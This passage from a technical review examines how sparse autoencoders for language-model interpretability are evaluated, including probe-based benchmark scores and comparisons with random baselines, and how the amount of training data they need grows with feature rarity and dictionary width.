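Both edits can succeed even if researchers haven't found all the latents for a concept, because pushing a few important ones may be enough. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added two measures that set latents to zero. Zeroing removes a concept only if researchers have found nearly all the latents that represent it.

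Spurious correlation removal starts from a classifier with a bias. The researchers train it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it learns gender along with profession. Then they set the n latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

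where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_abl its accuracy after the edit, and A_oracle that of a classifier trained for profession directly. If these are 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, the edit has closed 0.14 of a gap of 0.35, and the score is 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation extends the idea to several classes at once. For each profession, the researchers train a classifier and find its n most relevant latents. They set those latents to zero and compare the damage to that classifier with the damage to the others. Write A_j for the accuracy of classifier j, and A_i,j for its accuracy after removing the latents of class i. The score is then

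mean of (A_j − A_i,j) where i = j, minus mean of (A_j − A_i,j) where i ≠ j

If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 0.25 and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 0.03, the dentist class contributes the difference, 0.22, to the score.

Chanin advises against using either measure. In four autoencoders trained on 1.5 billion tokens each, both scores fell during training when n was 500. Spurious correlation removal also fell with n = 10 in the two BatchTopK autoencoders. On the synthetic activations, where the true quality of the dictionaries is known, the rank correlation between that quality and targeted probe perturbation was −0.03 with n = 10. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 with n = 10 but −0.64 with n = 500. Even with n = 10, an artificial autoencoder with exactly the right features scored lower on spurious correlation removal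 than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Karvonen and colleagues had already noted that results for n = 500 don't agree with those for smaller n, and they based their conclusions on n = 20. They also found differences of 30% to 40% between types of autoencoder on spurious correlation removal, much larger than the noise. So the score may still be usable for big differences at small n, but it is a poor choice for comparing data budgets, because a score that drifts downwards during training could make the autoencoder trained on less data look better.

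### Can the scores tell learned features from random ones?

A stricter test of these measures is to apply them to models that should have no learned features to find. Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions: the model at initialisation, the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, and the model with all its weights replaced in this way except the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). In a fourth version, the control, each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so the same token had no consistent representation. Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens, and a smaller set of runs with a billion tokens gave similar results.

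In many of the comparisons, the fuzzing scores for the random models were close to those for the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Random networks can have interpretable features, probably because text already has them. Each token is one of tens of thousands, and a random network still turns each into a distinctive vector. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has different directions but the same sparse z. An autoencoder can recover the new directions. This argument is exact only for a single matrix, but Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that random networks with nonlinear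 layers preserve this sparse structure or even strengthen it.

Latents of this kind respond to one or a few tokens and are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The entropy is zero for a latent that responds to a single token. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was mostly lower and did not rise. So the autoencoders had learned different things from the two kinds of model, but the interpretability score didn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't evidence of interesting features, not that autoencoders fail on trained models.

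Karvonen and colleagues ran the same test on Pythia-1B with their benchmark and got a more favourable result. Autoencoders on the trained model did much better than those on the random one on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, and slightly better on automated interpretability. The difference on interpretability may be due to their use of detection instead of fuzzing. Part of the gap in sparse probing comes from the models themselves, because a classifier that reads the activations directly, without an autoencoder, got 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one. On targeted probe perturbation, the random model's autoencoders scored higher, which Karvonen and colleagues also attribute to the weaker classifiers on that model.

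Korznikov and colleagues turned the test around. They kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder, mostly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. One version had random decoder directions that never changed. Another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The results were:

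- Explained variance for JumpReLU autoencoders with an L0 of 160 was 0.85 with full training, 0.79 soft-frozen, 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder.
- The average interpretability score for BatchTopK was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 soft-frozen. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.
- Sparse probing accuracy for BatchTopK at an L0 of 225 was 0.70 both with full training and with a frozen decoder, and 0.65 with a frozen encoder.
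- RAVEL scores for BatchTopK were 0.72 to 0.74 with full training, up to 0.78 soft-frozen, 0.57 to 0.62 with a frozen decoder and 0.63 with a frozen encoder.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the standard measures do not prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. This seems right, but the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6 and still keep the required 0.8 similarity with its starting direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 reflects a lot of learning. The encoder was also free to learn whenever the decoder was frozen.

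Two of Chanin's controls help explain the remaining matches. In one, he shuffled the decoder directions of a trained *Gemma Scope* autoencoder, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but wrote another latent's direction. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random ones and set the threshold to give the same L0.

| Measure | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Random weights |
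|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal, n = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, n = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to sparse probing or automated interpretability, because both use only the encoder. This helps explain why autoencoders with a trained encoder and a frozen random decoder do well on them. When all the weights were random, every score fell. Chanin counts this as a pass for all six measures, but the pass is weak at best for targeted probe perturbation, where the trained score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

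The table also shows that some scores have a narrow range. Sparse probing with five latents scores 0.744 for random weights and 0.858 for a well-trained autoencoder, so a drop of 0.02 is about a sixth of the gain from training. The random autoencoder's interpretability score, 0.694, is about what a judge would get by always answering "not active".

Even a difference larger than the evaluation noise may be due to the random seed used in training. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the four variants better than chance: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL. On several of the other scores, including ordinary sparse probing with k = 1, a different variant scored best with each seed.

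## Why do rare features need more data?

An autoencoder can learn a feature only from activations that contain it, and a small sample may contain none. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction p of all activations. One activation drawn at random lacks it with probability 1 − p, so U independent draws all lack it with probability

(1 − p)^U ≈ e^(−pU)

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Koriagin and colleagues use this formula to motivate their experiment.

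A feature present on one activation in ten million appears an average of 0.5 times in a sample of 5 million activations, and the chance that the sample misses it is e^(−0.5), or 61%. At 50 million activations, the average is 5 and the chance of absence is 0.7%. At 500 million, the average is 50 and absence is practically impossible. Sample size matters much less for common features, since one present on one activation in 100,000 appears about 50 times even in the smallest of these samples.

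### Why one occurrence is not enough

An activation that contains a rare feature contains many other features too, and the autoencoder receives only their sum. Suppose 80 features are active at once, all equally strong and mutually perpendicular. The activation has a cosine similarity of 1/√80, or about 0.11, with each of them. A latent fitted to this one activation would represent the whole mixture, and training on it again would only fit the mixture more closely.

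More occurrences help because the other features change from one to the next. Imagine that someone could pick out n activations containing the feature, subtract the average of all activations, and take the mean of what is left. The feature's contribution would keep its size while the rest shrank in proportion to 1/√n. The cosine similarity between this mean and the feature's true direction would be about

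1 / √(1 + 79/n)

This reaches 0.7 at 76 occurrences and 0.9 at 337. A feature present on one activation in ten million occurs 337 times in about 3.4 billion activations.

Real training is harder than this in some ways, because the autoencoder has no labels showing which activations share a feature, and it must also learn a threshold for when the latent should be active. It is easier in another way, because other latents may already account for the common features. If they remove 80% of the interfering variance, 79 becomes 15.8 in the formula, and about 67 occurrences are enough for a similarity of 0.9. The number of occurrences needed is therefore uncertain, but it is probably well above one.

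### Occurrences that come in runs

The formula also assumes independent draws, but a text that mentions an obscure river once will often mention it again. Suppose our feature is active on 20 tokens in every 1,024-token sequence where it appears. If its overall frequency is still one in ten million, only about one sequence in 195,000 contains it. The chance of missing it depends on how the trainer collects the activations. The last column below follows the sampling scheme of Ghosh and colleagues, who keep a random share of the activations from about 488,000 sequences.

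| Unique activations | Average occurrences | Chance of absence, independent draws | Chance of absence, whole sequences kept | Chance of absence, random share of 488,000 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.5 | 61% | 98% | 63% |
| 50 million | 5 | 0.7% | 78% | 11% |
| 500 million | 50 | Practically 0 | 8% | 8% |

With whole sequences, a sample of 50 million activations lacks the feature more than three times out of four. When the feature is present, its 20 or so occurrences usually come from a single text, so averaging over them removes less of the interference. With the random share, increasing the sample from 50 to 500 million activations gives ten times as many occurrences but barely changes the chance that the feature is absent, because the larger sample comes from the same texts.

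Koriagin and colleagues therefore don't claim that the coverage argument guarantees anything. The argument also doesn't predict where explained variance levels off, which happened at tens to hundreds of millions of unique activations in their largest runs. They measured explained variance on a million held-out activations, and a feature as rare as this one would be missing from a set that size about 90% of the time.

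### Which concepts get their own latent

The best evidence that frequency matters in a real language model comes from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for latents dedicated to particular concepts. They gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the description identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

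The researchers found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in even the largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. To see why some concepts get a latent and others don't, they tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Concepts with frequent names nearly always had a latent, while those with very rare names did not.

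The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was similar across the four categories. In all three autoencoders, it was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents, so the widest had even odds of including a concept mentioned a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three autoencoders roughly coincided. They extrapolated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

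These results concern the size of the dictionary, not directly the amount of data. A concept may lack a latent because the autoencoder saw too few examples or because more common concepts had taken all the latents. A shortage of latents would be enough to produce the pattern, as Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show with a simple model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the loss whenever it appears without a latent, and a smaller sparsity penalty λ whenever it appears with one. Giving a latent to a feature of frequency p then reduces the average loss by p(1 − λ), so the best dictionary of N latents covers the N most common features, even with unlimited data. If the nth most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/n, as in Zipf's law for words, the frequency below which concepts lack latents is proportional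 to 1/N, much as Templeton and colleagues observed.

If an autoencoder can learn a feature only after it has appeared some fixed number of times, and the rarest feature in a dictionary of N latents has a frequency of about 1/N, then the data needed is proportional to N. At 337 occurrences per feature, the figure from the idealised example above, 12 million latents would need about 4 billion activations and a billion latents would need 337 billion. The largest run described so far used 40 billion. Templeton and colleagues instead sized their training by looking for the lowest loss at a given amount of compute. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, so on that schedule each latent gets less data as the dictionary widens.

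The autoencoders' training text closely resembled Claude's, so a concept that was rare in one was probably rare in the other. A rare concept may therefore lack a latent because Claude represents it weakly or not at all, in which case showing the autoencoder more examples would not help. The reconstruction can also preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

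### What the mathematics guarantees

Mathematicians studied dictionary learning, the problem of writing data as sparse sums of unknown directions, long before anyone applied it to language models. One line of results deals with the number of samples. In *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013) define the cost of a dictionary on a data point as the lowest value of squared error plus sparsity penalty that any choice of coefficients can reach. They prove that, with high probability, the average cost over n samples is within η of the true expected cost for every allowed dictionary at once, where

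η ∝ √(log n / n)

The dictionary with the lowest loss on the samples therefore has a loss on new data at most 2η higher than that of the best possible dictionary. The constant in front depends mainly on how many numbers the dictionary contains. A dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B contains about 38 million, because each latent has a direction made up of 2,304 numbers.

A hundred times more data, from 5 to 500 million samples, makes η about nine times smaller. We can infer little about rare features from this, because the loss is an average over all the data. Leaving out a feature present on one activation in ten million raises the average squared error by only about a ten-millionth of the feature's squared size. If we ignore the constant and set that size to 1, η falls below a ten-millionth only at about 3.6 quadrillion samples. The theorem gives an upper bound on the data needed,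 surely a very loose one here, and the coverage argument gives a lower bound in the tens of millions, but neither argument narrows the gap between them.

The theorem's main assumption is that samples are independent, which language-model activations are not. The theorem also evaluates each dictionary using its best possible coefficients, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to compute them in a single encoder step and may do so badly. Even where the theorem applies, it bounds only the loss. Two very different dictionaries can have nearly the same loss, so the bound doesn't show that the learned directions are the true ones.

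Whether the true directions are the only ones that fit is a separate problem. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a uniqueness theorem under these conditions:

- Every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features, with non-negative strengths, out of M possible ones.
- No combination of up to 2K feature directions comes close to cancelling out. If two different sets of K strengths gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2K directions adding up to zero, so this condition rules that out.
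- Every set of K features occurs together somewhere, in such varied strengths that a finite number of lower-dimensional slices can't cover all the cases.

Earlier proofs showed that no other dictionary with the same M and K fits sufficiently varied data. Peng and colleagues also rule out any dictionary that uses fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary that uses fewer than twice as many active features.

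These conditions are hard to meet. Sparse autoencoders always leave some error, so nobody knows whether activations are exact sparse sums, and K is also unknown. No finite sample meets the variety condition. With 16,384 features and K = 32, there are about 10^99 possible sets, and most of them combine features that would make no sense together in a text. The theorem therefore applies to all the inputs that a model could represent, and doesn't give the number of activations needed. Ghosh and colleagues assume a similar uniqueness property, without proving it, in their theorem on matching autoencoders trained with less and more data.

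A second theorem by Peng and colleagues is closer to practice, because it allows a dictionary that has fewer latents than there are features and is only nearly optimal. It guarantees that a dictionary of m latents recovers a feature if the feature's frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. If the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers only on the order of √m features, which for m = 16,384 is 128 times an unknown constant. The dictionaries in their simulations recovered many more. Like the first theorem, this one measures loss over the whole distribution of inputs, so the guarantee covers only the most common features even with unlimited data.

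### Features that always occur together

An autoencoder cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in its training data, however much of that data it sees. Suppose a model has one feature for the Georgian language and another for the Georgian script, and every Georgian text in the training data uses that script. If the relative strength of the two features never changes, their combined contribution to the activations is always a multiple of the same vector. A single latent pointing along that vector reconstructs the contribution perfectly and uses one active latent instead of two. If the relative strength varies, the contributions spread over part of a plane, and many pairs of directions reconstruct them equally well. Adding Georgian text written in Latin letters could help separate the features.

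Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming, in their second theorem, that whenever one feature is active, any other has at least some fixed chance of being inactive.

Coverage also matters for separating features that nearly always occur together, but here it depends on how often one appears without the other. If two features appear on one activation in 10,000 and only one in a thousand of these has the first without the second, these exceptions make up one in ten million of all activations. A sample of five million activations would contain none of them 61% of the time, even though each feature would appear about 500 times. A common feature can therefore need as much data as a rare one. Even a sample that includes the exceptions may not be enough, because merging the two features frees a latent and adds some error only on those few activations.

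Hierarchies cause a milder problem. Whenever a "poodle" feature is active, a "dog" feature should be too. Write z₁ and z₂ for the strengths of dog and poodle. For any λ of zero or more,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The right-hand side is a different dictionary that gives exactly the same activations. Its dog and poodle latents are active on the same inputs as before, but the poodle direction has changed. If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and λ is 1, the old and new poodle directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. Data of this kind can determine when a latent should be active without determining its decoder direction, so two autoencoders could have poodle latents that are active on exactly the same inputs and still look different when their directions are compared.

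### Features that form a continuous family

Some features may vary along several dimensions rather than having the single direction we have assumed so far. For example, a model might represent the time of day as a point on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call such multidimensional features "feature manifolds" and ask whether they could use up latents that would otherwise go to rare features.

In one experiment, small ReLU autoencoders were trained on points from a circle. Four latents could cover the circle roughly, but autoencoders with more latents divided it into shorter arcs, one per latent, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. The training loss may therefore favour splitting a common continuous feature over learning a rare one, because a small gain on many activations can outweigh a large gain on very few.

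In their model, the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and a feature with n latents has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−β). A large α means that frequencies fall quickly, and a small β means that extra latents on the same feature keep paying off. If α is smaller than β, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the number of latents N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

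N^((1+β)/(1+α))

so a shrinking share of the latents goes to new features. One continuous feature can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, and β was well below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features. More data would not fix this, since it is the best solution for the loss even when the frequencies are known exactly.

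Whether real autoencoders behave this way depends on α and β, and the evidence on both is weak. Michaud and colleagues first suggest that α is 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly firing frequencies fall from one latent to the next in *Gemma Scope* autoencoders. This estimate looks mistaken, because the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), and the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative. They also give an estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on the rate at which language models improve with size, but call it highly speculative. They measured a β of about 0.05 on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, which could absorb at least 10,000 latents. If α is 0.34 and β is 0.05, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents would learn only about six times as many features.

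The strongest counter-evidence comes from the same paper. In the experiments on the circle and the spheres, every point was the same distance from the centre, as if the feature always had the same intensity. When the intensity varied, which the paper describes as more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A continuous feature would then take up a handful of latents and leave the rest for other features.

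Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in *Gemma Scope* autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. Latents that share a manifold should have decoder directions very close to those of their neighbours, but few did. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined further, with about 262,000 latents, all of these neighbours were dead over more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in the group responded to single digits or letters, and they wonder whether the autoencoder had begun to tile a manifold there and then lost one latent of each pair.

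## How does the data needed grow with the size of the dictionary?

A wider dictionary needs more data, but how much more depends on whether one counts all presentations of activations or only the different activations. Gao and colleagues found that the number of presentations needed before the error stops falling grows more slowly than the number of latents. Koriagin and colleagues found that the number of different activations needed for a training run of fixed length grows roughly in proportion to the number of latents.

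### Training until the error stops falling

Gao and colleagues tried both of the stopping rules described earlier: the lowest error for a given amount of compute, and convergence. They took the compute rule from a note by Anthropic (2024), *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*. Under this rule, data grows more slowly than the number of latents, as in the runs of Templeton and colleagues. Compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. If, for example, the number of latents grows as compute to the power 0.55, the number of steps grows as compute to the power 0.45, and therefore as the number of latents to the power 0.82.

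Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew about as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about 1.5 times as many tokens for GPT-2 small and 1.6 times as many for GPT-4. A dictionary a thousand times wider takes about 63 and 89 times as many, respectively, so the presentations per latent fall to about a sixteenth and an eleventh.

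They point out that this can't continue forever. A latent in a TopK autoencoder learns only when it fires (apart from the auxiliary loss for dead latents). If presentations grow as n^0.65 and k stays fixed, the number of firings per latent shrinks toward zero as n^(−0.35), which would eventually leave most latents near their random starting directions. The exponent could still stay very slightly below 1, because an infinitely wide dictionary of random directions would already contain one pointing along any given activation and so would have nothing to learn. But this effect sets in so slowly that they doubt it matters at realistic sizes.

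Both exponents are rough. The number of tokens needed to converge depends on the learning rate, and the highest learning rate that still converged fell as 1/√n. Gao and colleagues tried only widely spaced learning rates and call the individual fits noisy, especially for GPT-4. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, isn't part of the series because they lacked the compute to train it to convergence.

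They also fitted a formula for the error that converged autoencoders on GPT-4 reach:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

L is one minus the explained variance. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n and is the error that remains however wide the dictionary is. With their coefficients (α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32, η = −0.085) and k = 32, the formula becomes approximately

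L = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

This gives an error of about 0.51 for 16,384 latents and 0.42 for 131,072. With k = 128, the exponent is −0.221, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected some error to remain however many latents are added, and suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise. The formula holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activation.

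In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used the GPT-4 exponent of 0.65 to assess how much training data the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders were given. If 4 billion tokens are right for the autoencoders with 16,384 latents, those with a million latents, which are 64 times as wide, need 64^0.65, or about 15, times as many. That is 60 billion tokens, but they were trained on 16 billion, about a quarter as many. However, if 4 billion was far more than the narrow autoencoders needed, 16 billion may have been enough for the wide ones.

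### How many different activations a run needs

In all of the above, more data also meant more training. Koriagin and colleagues separated the two by fixing the number of presentations and varying how many of them were repeats. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 32 on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, using web text from the public FineWeb dataset. They ran all 96 combinations of four widths (about 16,000 to 128,000 latents), three training lengths (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion presentations) and eight buffer sizes, from the full training length down to 1/128 of it. At the smallest buffer size, the optimiser passes over the same activations 128 times.

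Repeating activations lowers explained variance when the buffer is very small. With 128 million presentations and 16,000 latents, explained variance was 0.580 when only a million activations were unique and 0.639 when all 128 million were. With 32,000 latents, it was 0.587 and 0.661. Explained variance rose quickly as the buffer grew, then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues call a buffer sufficient if training on it gives an explained variance within 0.005 of the best in that sweep. The table gives the smallest sufficient buffer they tested, with the sweep's best explained variance in brackets.

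| Presentations | 16k latents | 32k latents | 64k latents | 128k latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 8 million (0.639) | 16 million (0.661) | 16 million (0.665) | 16 million (0.673) |
| 640 million | 20 million (0.652) | 40 million (0.680) | 80 million (0.700) | 80 million (0.711) |
| 1.28 billion | 20 million (0.653) | 40 million (0.681) | 80 million (0.703) | 160 million (0.720) |

In the bottom row, the sufficient buffer doubles every time the dictionary doubles, so it always contains about 1,200 unique activations per latent. The average latent therefore fires on about 39,000 different activations at every width, as in the 16,000-latent run described earlier.

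This regularity is less exact than it looks, because the buffer sizes also double at each step. For 16,000 latents, 10 million activations were too few and 20 million were enough, so the threshold lies between them. Koriagin and colleagues instead report a range of 20 to 40 million, which starts at the first buffer that passed. For 128,000 latents, the threshold lies between 80 and 160 million. Any growth rate between about n^0.67 and n^1.33 would produce the same bottom row, so proportional growth is the simplest reading of the results but not the only one.

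Growth is slower in the upper rows because the wide dictionaries hadn't finished training. Doubling the presentations from 640 million to 1.28 billion raised the best explained variance by less than 0.001 for the two narrower dictionaries, but by 0.0035 for 64,000 latents and 0.0087 for 128,000. The sufficient buffer for the widest dictionary also doubled, and it might rise again with longer training. An undertrained dictionary can seem to need little variety because its best run is still poor.

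The sufficient buffer also depends on the tolerance. With 640 million presentations and a tolerance of 0.0025, the sufficient buffers were 40, 80, 80 and 160 million from the narrowest dictionary to the widest. With a tolerance of 0.01, they were 20, 20, 40 and 40 million, so the widest dictionary needed a quarter as much. Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting once and report no error bars, so we don't know how often another random seed would change the sufficient buffer to the next larger or smaller size tested.

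Koriagin and colleagues also don't say how many activations they kept from each sequence they sampled from FineWeb, so it is unclear how many texts each buffer represents. If they kept whole sequences, taking fewer activations from each of more texts might reach the plateau with a smaller buffer, since neighbouring activations are so alike.

### Other layers, models and kinds of text

Koriagin and colleagues found the same rise and plateau in every other setting they tried, always with 32,000 latents. At layers 5, 15 and 25 of Llama-3.1 8B, explained variance levelled off at 0.713, 0.681 and 0.697. They switched to TopK autoencoders for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 to save compute. There, explained variance levelled off at 0.796 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.743 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Similarly, Gao and colleagues had found that larger models in the GPT-4 family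 needed wider autoencoders to reach the same error at a fixed k.

These checks use only one dictionary width, so they provide little evidence about the effect of width. Zaher and colleagues fitted a version of Gao and colleagues' error formula separately to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 published *Gemma Scope* autoencoders. They found that the benefit of a wider dictionary varies a lot with depth. It was smaller in layers where the activations locally spread over more dimensions or lie on a more curved surface. Predictions from two such measurements explained 83% of the variance in this benefit in the smaller model and 96% in the larger, when tested on blocks of layers left out of the fit. If the benefit of extra latents differs between layers, the number of activations needed to train them may differ too.

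Changing the rule that selects active latents made no visible difference to the amount of data needed. With 640 million presentations, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders all needed 40 million unique activations. The JumpReLU autoencoder reached a much higher explained variance (0.763, against 0.680 and 0.681 for the other two), but it had about 100 active latents per activation instead of 32, so its score isn't comparable with theirs.

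The JumpReLU autoencoder had three times as many active latents as the BatchTopK autoencoder. In a buffer of 20 million activations, its average latent fired on about 61,000 different activations. This was more than the 39,000 that were enough for the BatchTopK autoencoder, yet the 20-million buffer was still too small. This suggests, based on one sweep, that the number of unique activations per latent predicts the plateau better than the number of different activations on which a latent fires.

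Koriagin and colleagues also replaced the web text with mathematical text and with Python code, again using 32,000 latents and 640 million presentations. They tested each autoencoder on held-out activations from the same kind of data it was trained on.

| Text | 20 million unique | 40 million | 80 million | 640 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.6523 | 0.6608 | 0.6649 | 0.6673 |
| Python | 0.7081 | 0.7119 | 0.7143 | 0.7155 |

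Python needed 40 million unique activations, the same as web text, and mathematics needed 80 million, so neither specialised domain needed less variety than the web. The difference between Python and mathematics is small. At 40 million, Python fell 0.0036 short of the run without repeats, within the limit of 0.005, and mathematics fell 0.0065 short. The experiment doesn't test whether a buffer of one kind of text is enough for an autoencoder that people will use on another.

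### Measures other than explained variance

A buffer that is large enough for reconstruction might be too small for interpretable features. To check this, Koriagin and colleagues ran four measures from SAEBench on 24 of the autoencoders trained with 640 million presentations. For each measure, they report the smallest buffer whose score was within 5% of the range between the best and worst scores in the sweep, counting from the best.

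| Measure | 16k latents | 32k latents | 64k latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, within 0.005 | 20 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Squared error | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| Automated interpretability | 40 million | 160 million | 160 million |
| Absorption | 80 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Sparse probing, one or a few latents | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |

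The first two rows show how much the definition of "enough" matters. Squared error and explained variance contain the same information on a fixed set of activations, but for 16,000 latents one reaches its threshold at 20 million and the other at 80 million. Most of that gap presumably comes from their different tolerances.

The thresholds in the interpretability row are two to four times larger than those for explained variance, but they may not be reliable. The interpretability score was high at every buffer size and changed only modestly, and 5% of such a small range can be smaller than the score's noise. If the score varied between 0.80 and 0.82, for instance, 5% of the range would be 0.001, a quarter of the standard deviation that Chanin measured. Sparse probing also hardly changed with buffer size, so its low thresholds don't show that probing needs less data than reconstruction.

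Absorption, by contrast, didn't improve steadily with more unique activations, and for 32,000 and 64,000 latents it got worse as the buffer grew. Absorption lowers the training loss, so this needn't mean that anything went wrong. Koriagin and colleagues conclude that reconstruction and the separation of concepts need separate tests. They still recommend choosing the buffer by explained variance, since none of the other measures dropped sharply at that size. That seems reasonable for these four measures, but they don't include a comparison of individual features.

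### What a repeated activation is worth

Predicting the plateau for other settings requires estimating how much repeated data is worth compared with fresh data. Koriagin and colleagues used a formula from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which studied what to do when the supply of text for language models runs out. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, some for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. Up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once.

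The formula assumes that every pass is worth a little less than the one before. If R counts the repeats after the first pass, the value of an activation at repeat r is e^(−r/R*), compared with 1 for a fresh one. R* is the repetition scale, the number of repeats after which an activation's value has dropped to 1/e, or 37%. Adding up the value of all passes over U unique activations gives an effective count:

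R = N / U − 1

N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

N is the number of presentations. The 1 in the square brackets stands for the first pass, and the rest for the repeats. If R is much smaller than R*, N_eff is close to N, and repeats are almost as good as fresh activations. If R is much larger, the exponential approaches zero and N_eff approaches its upper limit, U × (1 + R*). The formula describes diminishing returns but doesn't explain them, and N_eff isn't a count of anything in the data.

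Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R* at about 15 for language models. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted one value to all their autoencoders, they got 13.7, surprisingly close given how different the two kinds of network are. But their results fit better if R* depends on the dictionary size D:

R* = c × D^(−γ)

With c = 103.3 and γ = 0.526, R* is about 24 for 16,000 latents, 17 for 32,000, 12 for 64,000 and 8 for 128,000. Each doubling of the dictionary multiplies R* by 0.69. Replaying a buffer indefinitely would thus be equivalent to training on at most 25 times as many fresh activations as the buffer holds for the smallest dictionary, and 9 times as many for the largest. This version was chosen using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The criterion improved by 77, far more than the penalty for one extra parameter.

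### The fitted law

The complete formula for explained variance has three parts:

EV = E∞ − A × D^(−α) − B × N_eff^(−β)

E∞ is the explained variance that an infinitely wide dictionary would reach with unlimited data. Its fitted value, 0.760, is an extrapolation, since the best result in the grid is 0.720. It applies only to this layer and to k = 32. The second term, with A = 0.328 and α = 0.486, is the explained variance lost by having too few latents. The third, with B = 0.440 and β = 0.477, is the explained variance lost by having too little effective data.

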